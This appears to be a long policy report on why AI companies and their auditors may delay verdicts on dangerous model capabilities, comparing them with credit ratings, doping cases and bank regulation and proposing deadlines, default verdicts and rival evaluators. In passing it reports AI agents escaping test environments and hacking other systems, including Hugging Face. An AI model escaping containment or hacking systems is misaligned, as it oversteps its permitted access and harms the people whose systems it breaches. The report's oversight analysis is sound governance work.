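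A public promise can have some legal force even without its own penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised an independent audit it never had would risk a lawsuit. But S&P called its promises of integrity "puffery" when the government sued it, and an AI company could say something similar about a pledge that the president described as moral. Embarrassment may work better for the simplest commitments, because everyone will be able to see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, even if they can't tell how good the auditor is.

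The task force has used tougher language. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force is building a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). This could bring some evidence to the government sooner, but a company still deciding whether its model has crossed a threshold can say it has nothing to report yet. The task force has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

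The signatories also did not agree on who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, and she questions the objectivity of any firm that reviews controls it helped design. Another working auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut. An auditor who asks for four months and access to staff messages will often lose the contract to one who asks for three weeks and a slide presentation. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and could gain from rules that favour established firms, but the problem they describe is real.

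Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. This omission matters more than any other for the length of the lag. By contrast, the largest listed American companies must file their audited accounts within 60 days of the end of the financial year, and investors notice if the auditor has not signed. An AI company that hires an auditor on 31 December will have kept its promise even if the auditor doesn't report until 2028, or never reports.

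### Why an auditor might prefer to wait

An honest auditor can still share its client's interest in a late verdict. The company can interview several firms and choose the one that demands the most proof before raising an alarm. That firm may sincerely believe in its high standard, but the company hired it because of that belief.

Once an audit begins, the company controls the evidence. It can hand over documents slowly, and an auditor that lacks a document has a good reason not to reach a conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI developers can already "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that use private information.

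The auditor also has a contract to protect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it earns $5 million a year from an AI company and hopes to keep the work for four more years, or $20 million in all. In March it finds that a model has probably crossed a threshold. If it reports this at once, it has a 40% chance of losing the contract. If it gathers evidence for three more months while the company prepares safeguards, the chance falls to 20%. Waiting therefore saves the auditor $4 million on average. There is also a 1% chance that something goes badly wrong in those three months and costs the auditor $100 million in lawsuits and lost clients, but the auditor still gains an average of $3 million by waiting.

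Now suppose the contract lasts a fixed four years and the company can neither cancel nor renew it. The auditor loses no fees by reporting in March, while waiting costs it $1 million. The company still pays the auditor but can no longer punish it for bad news. In this example, the power to end the contract matters more than who pays for it.

The accord is meant to get problems fixed, so an auditor may also think it helpful to give the company time to fix one before putting it in writing. The auditor would then truthfully report that the controls work, and nobody outside would learn that they hadn't worked earlier.

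The best evidence that such incentives affect auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists published the results of a two-year experiment there. They assigned auditors to randomly chosen factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

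The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment. It also measured false reports rather than late ones, and a smokestack reading is much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI model could do a scientist's job. Still, auditors in Gujarat were reporting what their clients wanted to hear, and they largely stopped when the clients no longer chose them.

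### The proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues published their proposals in January, eight months before the accord. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from more demand for audits.

They call for other ways of paying auditors to be "urgently explored", so that auditors depend less on the companies they audit. Every large developer could pay into a common fund, with an outside body assigning the auditors, as Senator Franken's board would have done for credit ratings. Insurers or the government could also pay. An insurer that covers an AI company's accidents would have reason to want bad news early, although it might care little about disasters too large for any policy to cover. A government fund would depend on politicians, who could cut it after an unwelcome finding.

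The paper also proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies. This matters because the large accounting firms do other business with AI developers. In 2024 PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT for businesses, and in 2025 Deloitte announced that it would offer Claude to its 470,000 staff. Neither relationship proves bias, but readers of an audit would want to know about it. Disclosure alone does not make auditors work faster, and readers may not know how much to discount a report by an auditor with such ties.

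Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. If every contract had to guarantee the same minimum access and right to publish, a company could not choose an auditor willing to accept less.

Cooling-off periods would keep people from moving directly between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. One member of METR's autumn team had a job offer from the company under review. American law already bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if one of the company's top financial officers recently worked on its audit while at that firm. Staffing audits under such a rule would be harder in AI, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked at one of the companies.

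An "auditor of auditors" would set standards and could revoke auditors' accreditation. Brundage and colleagues model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board charges listed companies a compulsory fee based largely on their size, so no company can punish it by taking its business elsewhere. It inspects a sample of past audits. An AI version could also check how long each auditor took to report a problem after finding it, which would give auditors a reason to be prompt as well as accurate.

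The last proposal is for findings to expire. Each would state the assumptions behind it and stop being valid when an important one no longer held, for example because the company had released a new model or had a serious incident. Under the accord, an old favourable report can stay in use until someone writes a new one. If it expired, the company would need a new verdict to keep its clearance, so it would have a reason to help the auditor finish. But expiry would change little unless customers, insurers or the law required a valid report.

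A fixed lifetime would also require evaluators to work faster than they have so far. METR published its spring review 87 days after the verdict it examined, so a finding valid for 90 days from that verdict would have expired three days after publication. Some firms are already planning for frequent checks. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC that combines an ordinary security audit with quarterly retests of AI agents.

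### Cost, access and the shortage of experts

Cost is a weak objection for the companies that signed. If an audit cost $20 million a year, an invented but generous figure, Anthropic would earn that much in less than three hours at its recent revenue. Smaller developers could not afford it as easily, and Desai argues that requirements should match the risk. Requiring the same audit of every developer might protect the largest companies from competition.

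Experts are harder to find than money. METR's autumn study of the pace of research at one company took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's work. Repeating it at all six companies every quarter would take about 14 people working full time. That is a small number for an accounting firm, but biology, hacking and misalignment would each need different specialists. Desai notes that people who test models and people who audit companies have different skills, and that neither group can automatically assess everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia, and worry that increasing the supply of auditors too fast could lower quality. The companies agreed to hire an auditor within four weeks.

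Companies have good reasons to limit access, since an auditor who sees how a model was trained could leak that information to a competitor or a foreign state. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into the models because they were so complex. One answer in the paper is to let only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board, and sometimes a regulator, could read the full report while the public got a shorter one.

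Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They describe the first of their four levels as the best current practice. They recommend that the most advanced companies soon move to the second, where auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company says. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so no auditor hired this December can rule out such deception.

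Ordinary office records may be the most useful material when a verdict is late. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about security months before its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An auditor who saw only the final test results would have missed those concerns. The paper therefore says auditors should have access to staff interviews and records of decision-making. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether even Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. It may not as long as Anthropic can drop a question midway through a review, as it did with METR.

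### Governments that could decide instead

A government does not sell the model, so it loses no revenue when it announces bad news. By December several governments had, or were considering, some power over models that might be too dangerous. These powers differ in who decides and in what forces a decision by a certain date.

| Arrangement | Who could stop a model | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
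| White House accord | The company | Nothing |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The company | Up to 30 days of early access, if the company offers it |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Nothing fixed for finishing an evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | New US regulator | The regulator's evaluation |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | New US regulator | The launch, which has to wait for approval |
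| SAFE AI Act (draft) | New US regulator | Evaluation by officials inside the company |
| Amodei's plan (proposed) | US government | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days between generations of models |

The June order, described in Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), invites companies to show their models with the strongest hacking abilities to national security agencies before release. Companies can decline, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The 30-day limit at least makes slow testing visible, but it lets a company launch by default if an agency has not finished in time.

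The European Commission has the strongest powers already in force. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The EU's AI Act also sets an unusually early deadline. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ calculations. The law then presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and extra safety duties apply unless the Commission accepts the company's argument that it does not. Because the deadline depends on an amount of computation the company can measure, the company gains nothing by delaying a judgement. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger and does not show whether a model can help build a weapon.

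The Commission's investigations have no such deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, and by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could open that month, four months after the powers took effect. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission would have little power over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

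All three proposals in Congress would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer. None has become law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have more freedom to decide what counts as dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The company would then lose money each day it waited for a verdict, so it would want to hand over its evidence quickly. The regulator might delay instead, since people would blame it for approving a dangerous model but might never hear about a safe one it held back.

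The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see evidence as it appeared instead of waiting for a report. It would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models do, so they would pay for more of the harm that waiting causes. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR is right that the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles about every 3.6 months, it would double about five times in that period.

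In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads a company his plan would regulate, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would work as an interim measure, and it would cover use inside the company, which a rule about launches can miss. METR's eleven-week study would have fitted into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Someone would still have to decide which models count as "much stronger", though that is easier to judge than whether a model is dangerous.

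David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would use the rules for their own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford compliance more easily than a start-up can. But the wait would hurt companies with the strongest models most, and Anthropic is one of them.

### The Commerce Department and Anthropic's two models

The clearest example of a government acting quickly came on 12 June, less than two weeks after the June order, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic got them back on the market on 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts these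 events and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaimed one.

No safety framework has made a company take its best products off sale at such short notice. The department had no revenue from the models to protect, and it could restrict them first and settle the details later, as a sports federation can with a provisional suspension.

But the government has interests of its own. It wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and its security agencies want to use the most capable models. It had also quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in the year, when the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift certain limits on military use of Claude. The quarrel does not show that the June action was retaliation, but retaliation is hard to rule out because export controls, unlike a published safety framework,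 do not state in advance what a model must be able to do before the government acts.

The government has kept its testing rules private as well. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met with the leading companies in August to clear up confusion about how it would regulate their models, and that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the government's verdicts with its policy, as they can with Anthropic's.

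Most of the government's expertise is in the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small part of the Commerce Department that tests new models. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

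The move may have an innocent explanation, since a White House official told The Information about coordination problems. But the White House also negotiated the accord, opposes new AI legislation and has promised to keep the industry moving. If CAISSI's staff found in the spring that a signatory's model had crossed a threshold, they would be reporting it to people who had praised the companies for policing themselves.

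## Which safeguards worked, and which carry over to AI

The nine cases differ in how long the verdict took, what the decider gained by waiting and how good the evidence of bias is.

| Case | What the decider gained by waiting | Lag | What happened while it stayed silent | Who could step in | Evidence of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron's credit rating, 2001 | Fees from Enron's future bonds | 20 to 42 days | Enron stayed investment grade | Nobody could change the rating | Weak |
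| Mortgage securities, 2007 | Fees from the banks' next deals | About 5 months for deals that S&P's staff flagged in February | Old ratings stood and new CDOs went on sale | Nobody could change the ratings | Strong for S&P's models, fair for its downgrades |
| Delisting | Listing and trading fees | 360 days on Nasdaq, 1 day to over 2 years on the NYSE | Shares kept trading | SEC | Weak |
| Markets policing their own traders | Goodwill and income from member firms | 3 to just over 6 years | Nobody opened a serious case | SEC | Strong for the NASD, mixed for the NYSE and CBOE |
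| Russian athletes, 2011 to 2014 | Bribes for officials, sponsorship for the federation | 21 to 28 months for Liliya Shobukhova | Athletes kept competing | WADA, by appeal | Very strong |
| Chinese swimmers, 2021 | Nothing for CHINADA, though WADA avoided a costly appeal | Verdict before the Games, but no suspensions | Swimmers stayed eligible | WADA and the swimming federation, by appeal | Weak |
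| Anthropic's automated-research threshold, 2026 | Less scrutiny before a share sale, though an early verdict had attractions too | 12 to 118 days | Research went on | Nobody, under the company's policy | Suggestive |
| Early safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Lower costs and fewer limits on staff | None in biology, unknown for autonomy | Customers got safeguards, OpenAI's own staff did not | California's attorney general | Weak |
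| White House accord, 2026 | Auditors would keep their contracts | No audits yet | Companies carry on | Nobody, under the accord | None yet |

In nearly every case, withholding a verdict left things as they were, which usually suited the decider. The biology safeguards were the exception, because Anthropic and OpenAI applied them while the companies were still unsure.

The lags were longest where outsiders could not see the evidence. Newspapers wrote about Enron's accounts within a day of its results, and the agencies acted within weeks. The Russian athletes' blood values and the complaints about dealers stayed in private files for years. Anthropic's lag looks short by comparison, but its models were changing much faster. At the pace METR estimates, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double within 118 days.

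The last column partly reflects who investigated each case. The strongest evidence comes from S&P, the NASD and the athletics federation, where people with legal powers read emails, minutes or bank records. Nobody has published a similar search of an AI company's records on the timing of a verdict, so "weak" may mean that the decider was honest or only that nobody looked. We also can't tell from these cases how often deciders delay, because most of the cases became famous after something had gone wrong.

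### Where AI differs

A borrower eventually repays its bonds or defaults, so researchers can check years later whether a rating agency was right. A model that has crossed a threshold may never cause a disaster, either because its safeguards held or because nobody misused it. If nothing happens, a company that wrongly said its model had not crossed the threshold looks the same as one that said so correctly. Concern for reputation probably restrains rating agencies somewhat, but it restrains AI companies less because their wrong verdicts are less likely to be exposed.

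People disagree about whether Anthropic's November filing counts as a verdict. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was tracking whether Anthropic would formally decide by May 2027 that a model had reached its next safety level. It judged that the filing did not settle the question because Anthropic hadn't named a specific model.

AI companies also hold nearly all the evidence about their unreleased models. Enron withheld figures from the rating agencies too, but outsiders could check the agencies' ratings against its bond prices every day. They have no such market price for a model that only its developer can use.

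They can also rewrite the threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor reports that a board member contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic had made a smaller change of the same kind in October 2024, when it turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing but no longer to automatic safeguards. Anthropic explained that such abilities, at the level it had first chosen, would not need the stricter standard. That may be right, and a young science needs room to correct its mistakes. But Anthropic can make such changes with only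 its own board's approval, after consulting its Trust, whereas Nasdaq needs the SEC's approval to change its delisting rules.

The last difference is competition. A federation can suspend a sprinter without making the race more dangerous, but when an AI company pauses, a less careful competitor may take the lead. An Anthropic executive gave this as a reason for dropping the pause, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

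### Changing who pays and who decides

Changing who pays the evaluator has worked fairly well. Investor-paid rating agencies were often quicker than the big three. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly once a central fund paid them and the factories no longer chose them. A similar fund would be a good way to pay the auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire.

But a fund can't change the incentives of a company that judges its own model, because the company's income comes from customers. Payment may not be an outside evaluator's main worry either. Bot Mutiny notes that METR took nothing from Anthropic for its autumn study except free use of the company's models, but METR still depended on the company for access.

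Moving the decision to a separate unit has a mixed record. The Athletics Integrity Unit has charged world champions and a powerful national federation. The NASD, the NYSE and CBOE all failed again after the SEC told them to improve. At Anthropic, two founders make the final decision. The company could give that decision to a unit with a head the founders can't dismiss and a budget set by independent directors. This would cost little and stop an executive from simply overruling the experts. But the experts would still work for the company, and many would gain if its shares rose.

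The blood-passport unit in Montreal, where officials don't know whose results they are reading, suggests an easier reform. An AI company can rarely hide from its staff which model they are testing, but it can take some choices away from people who know which answer would be convenient. If someone outside the team had randomly chosen which answers to recheck in Anthropic's February survey, the check could have corrected mistakes in both directions.

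### A numerical trigger for weak banks

A numerical trigger leaves the decision-maker less room to argue. The biggest test comes from American banking, where Congress required regulators to act once a bank's capital fell below set levels.

After hundreds of savings banks failed in the 1980s, critics blamed regulators for acting too late. In 1991 the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed how regulators had handled troubled banks. Its report, *Bank Supervision*, found that they should have used stronger measures in 37 of 72 cases. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with the banks' managers. They had no product to sell, so conflicts over revenue are evidently not the only cause of late verdicts.

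Congress passed the rule, called prompt corrective action, the same year. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) describes how it works. Regulators sort banks into five categories by their capital, which is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes. The further a bank falls, the more severe the action its regulator must take. An undercapitalised bank has to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital and usually has to limit its growth. Once a bank reaches the lowest category, the regulator generally has 90 days to close it or justify another course. The 90 days start when the bank's capital falls to a set level, so the regulator can't delay the deadline by staying silent.

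But a bank's reported capital falls only when the bank records a loss, which may be many months after borrowers stop paying. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in loans and $80 million in capital, or 8%, and property developers stop paying on $150 million of the loans. If the bank later writes off $65 million, its capital drops to $15 million, or 1.6% of its remaining loans. On paper, it has gone from sound to nearly insolvent in a single quarter. Because the bank prepares these accounts itself, it has some influence over when its capital reaches the trigger.

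Congress could have known this, because GAO had already called capital a lagging indicator in its 1991 report. GAO repeated the point in 2007, when hardly any banks were failing, though it found that regulators were generally applying the rule as written.

Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, a period that included the financial crisis, 569 banks went through the process. More than 300 banks failed from 2007 on, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the deposit insurance fund. Every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed cost the fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that never went through it.

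The comparison somewhat understates the rule's benefits because it leaves out banks that raised new capital to escape the trigger and survived, at no cost to the fund. Regulators told GAO that the rule encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. But the rule was supposed to keep losses small when banks failed, and there is little sign that it did.

Regulators often knew about the trouble well before a bank reached the trigger. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. The law let regulators act on other signs of weakness, such as bad management or bad loans, but did not require them to. In many cases they took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank failed or reached the trigger. The mandatory rule may even have made it easier to wait, since a hesitant official could tell himself that the trigger would eventually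 force a decision.

GAO tested other measures and found that overdue loans and a shortage of ready cash helped predict failure one or two years ahead. These measures were also better at identifying banks that failed without ever reaching the capital trigger. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers. Of the 29 experts it surveyed, 23 thought the rule needed changing, though they disagreed about how.

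### What a trigger for AI could measure

The rate at which test scores improve lags much as bank capital does, and the company under judgement also produces most of the figures.

Fixed tests also become too easy as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models complete half of tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. METR had to use new, harder tasks to measure this, and capabilities keep getting harder to measure. If a company had based its trigger on the tests of early 2025, every new model would soon have set it off, so the trigger would not have shown how dangerous the latest model was.

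Anthropic gave up fixed tests as triggers in 2024, saying that they could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. It instead required an argument that each model was far enough from the threshold. This is a sensible answer to bad tests, but it restores the decider's discretion, which a trigger is supposed to remove.

Banking suggests a compromise between these approaches, using several early measures with mild consequences attached to each. An AI company could start a review whenever training passes a set amount of computation, AI agents do a set share of its research, or its training methods become more efficient at a set rate. The company would then have to ask whether a model had crossed a threshold, though none of these measures would prove that it had. Anthropic writes in its policy that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding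 safeguards. It had not done so by 2 December, when it still listed the July version as current.

### Clocks and default verdicts

A deadline shortens the lag only if the decider can't postpone the start of the clock. Athletics officials could delay their six-month target by holding back the notice that starts it. Nasdaq's 30-day count starts automatically, based on closing prices, although its grace periods cancelled much of this benefit.

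For AI, the clock could start on the day most employees get access to a new model, which is how METR dated the models in its autumn study. A company might then delay the start by giving access to slightly fewer than half its employees. Adding a second starting point, such as the day the company's AI agents first use the model for large-scale research, would make that tactic less useful.

Deadlines can also be too short. Anthropic used to repeat its full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. It lengthened this to six months in 2024 because staff were testing so often that the quality of the tests suffered. A short deadline for a first answer, followed by a longer one for the full study, would avoid some of this problem.

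A deadline also needs a consequence that takes effect automatically. WADA could have forced a decision in the Russian cases, but only if someone there first set a deadline. A default can also favour delay, as when an automatic stay put Nasdaq's $5 million rule on hold.

The default with the best record comes from AI. In 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter biology safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of doubt alone. Under its current policy for automated research, Anthropic instead treats the threshold as met only "if we determine" that it is. Under a default like the one from 2025, the company's doubts in August would have led to safeguards.

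The 2025 example is limited evidence because the filters cost Anthropic little. A company facing an expensive default can also escape it by answering "no" on the last day, so the rule would have to specify who else must agree with a "no" before it counts.

### Restrictions while the question is open

Interim measures have one of the best records when they are used. Nasdaq's suspensions now protect new buyers during many appeals. But officials did not provisionally suspend Shobukhova before the London Olympics or the Chinese swimmers before Tokyo, which is a good argument for making such measures compulsory.

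AI companies have taken some interim measures voluntarily. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that by 30 November Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. Anthropic apparently went further than he expected, at some cost in future sales.

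But a pause in releases does little about research inside the company, where the danger that the automated-research threshold is meant to catch arises. A more relevant measure would limit how much computing power AI agents can use without a person's approval, or require a person to approve each large experiment they propose. The company could lift either restriction in a day if the alarm proved false.

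Zinner quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that, as Claude speeds up the company's work, Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes". That is a good reason to begin before the verdict, because a company that loses visibility will be worse at judging its models when the judgement matters most.

### Rival judges and backstops

Adding a rival judge is the safeguard with the strongest evidence of changing a decider's behaviour. S&P's ratings followed risk much more closely once Egan-Jones covered the same companies. The effect depended on Egan-Jones having its own customers and on everyone being able to compare the two ratings.

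AI could have something similar soon. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with some of them. If two organisations judged the same threshold on the same evidence, each would risk embarrassment if it missed something the other saw.

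The reviewers would have to work separately. The swimming federation added little to WADA's review of the Chinese case because the two bodies shared a file and discussed it first. Anthropic's policy creates a different problem by letting the company divide a risk report among several reviewers, as long as at least one sees each section. This makes good use of specialists, but it could leave only one reviewer for the section on automated research.

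Evaluators also need their own measurements. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should choose the measures themselves instead of only checking the ones a company has selected. Evaluators can already do this with a public model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, drew on METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators can do the same with an unreleased model only if the company gives them access.

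A backstop goes further, because it can decide if the first body doesn't. But no backstop in these cases combined speed, access to evidence and a public standard. The SEC took years, WADA could not collect its own evidence, and the Commerce Department acted quickly against Anthropic's models but had published no standard.

The new evaluators at Anthropic will have access but no power to decide. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In the meantime, evaluators could at least have an absolute right to publish one line saying that a threshold has been crossed, that it hasn't, or that they can't tell. That line would give competitors no technical help, and METR could already share its broadest conclusions about risk.

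### Anthropic's dates under a different rule

The most promising combination is a deadline that the company can't postpone, restrictions that start early, two independent evaluators and a default verdict. The rules below are this report's reconstruction of how this combination might have worked in 2026. Neither Anthropic nor METR has proposed these deadlines.

- The clock starts on the coverage date of a risk report, the date up to which it describes the company's models.
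- Two evaluators receive the private version when the company publishes the report, and each publishes a one-line answer within 30 days.
- Restrictions on research use inside the company start as soon as the company's figures, or an evaluator, make a crossing plausible.
- After 90 days, the company treats the threshold as crossed unless it and both evaluators have concluded that its models are clearly below it.

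| Event | What happened in 2026 | Under the reconstructed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage date of the risk report | 15 July | 15 July |
| Anthropic publishes the report | 14 August | 14 August |
| Restrictions on research use start | Nothing announced | 14 August |
| Evaluators' answers become public | 5 November | 13 September |
| Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed | 10 November | 13 October |
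| METR finishes its full study | 29 October | 29 October |

Anthropic published the report on 14 August, according to Webull. That was already within the 30 days its policy allows between the coverage date and publication, so the publication date would not have moved.

The start date of the restrictions would have changed the most. Brinsa recounts an admission in the private report that the acceleration might exceed two. That admission would have been enough to start the restrictions on 14 August, 88 days before Anthropic announced its verdict.

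The public would have had an outside opinion 53 days sooner. In September METR was only a month into its study, so its one-line answer would probably have been "can't tell". Even that would have shown readers more of the doubt than the public report did. Instead, readers waited until November, when AP (2026) reported METR's findings.

The verdict itself would have come only 28 days earlier, 90 days after the coverage date instead of 118. Even this depends on the word "clearly". METR reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. If leaning were enough for a "no", the default would never have applied, and the verdict would still have come in November. But METR's confidence interval for the acceleration still ran from 1.5 to 2.8 in the autumn, so neither side could have shown in October that the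 models were clearly below two.

Some steps would not have happened sooner under any deadline. METR needed eleven weeks for its work, and more models had to appear before anyone could tell a lasting trend from a lucky result. Anthropic also based its November verdict on forecasts, and it has not said when it made them. Evaluators could have seen the forecasts in August if they existed by then, but no rule could have produced them sooner if they depended on models that staff finished in October.

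The rules also would not have stopped the threshold from being rewritten on 8 July, a week before the coverage date. A simple addition would be to judge models by both the old and the new wording in the first report after a change. Anthropic could still have explained why the new wording was better, and readers could have seen whether the change affected the result.

The biggest weakness of the reconstruction is that it uses what Anthropic wrote when little depended on the wording. An author who knows that the word "plausible" will restrict colleagues' work may choose another word, and lawyers may edit the private report before anyone else sees it. The rules therefore refer to the company's figures and the evaluators' opinions as well as the company's own conclusion. This helps only if the evaluators can see the data behind the figures, because a company can choose a convenient calculation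 as easily as convenient wording.

### The cost of false alarms

The main objection is that quicker decisions will be wrong more often, and the record gives this some support. Egan-Jones reversed its ratings more often than its slower rivals did, and after Dodd-Frank the big rating agencies issued more false warnings without becoming more informative.

But a restriction can start early without rushing the verdict. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, precautions cost $10 million a day, and a model that has crossed the threshold does $100 million of harm a day without them. Under the reconstructed rules, precautions run for 60 days before the verdict, from 14 August to 13 October, and cost $600 million. Without them, a model that has crossed the threshold does $6 billion of harm in the same period.

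Now suppose that ten models set off the alarm but only three have crossed the threshold. Precautions for all ten cost $6 billion, and without them the three dangerous models would do $18 billion of harm. Even though seven of the ten alarms are false, the precautions are worth their cost if they prevent more than a third of the harm.

That condition is where the objection is strongest. If competitors carry on with equally dangerous models, restrictions at one company may prevent much less than a third. The restrictions may also be less reversible than they look, because a company can lift them in a day but can't get back 60 days of research. Suppose each interruption also costs the company $2 billion because a competitor gets ahead. The ten alarms would then cost $26 billion, more than the harm they could prevent, and the company would do better to wait for stronger evidence.

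Both problems shrink if the same rules apply to every leading company, which only a government or a binding agreement could ensure. Until then, a company acting alone should choose restrictions that slow it down as little as possible, such as logging and human approval of the largest experiments, and reserve a full halt for stronger evidence.

False alarms also hurt the reputation of whoever sets them off, as the runner Peter Bol found. An AI company about to sell shares would fear bad headlines too. It could avoid most of them by restricting every powerful new model from its first day of internal use and lifting the restrictions once the evaluators agree. Restrictions would then be routine and wouldn't alarm investors, and the company would have a reason to finish the assessment quickly.
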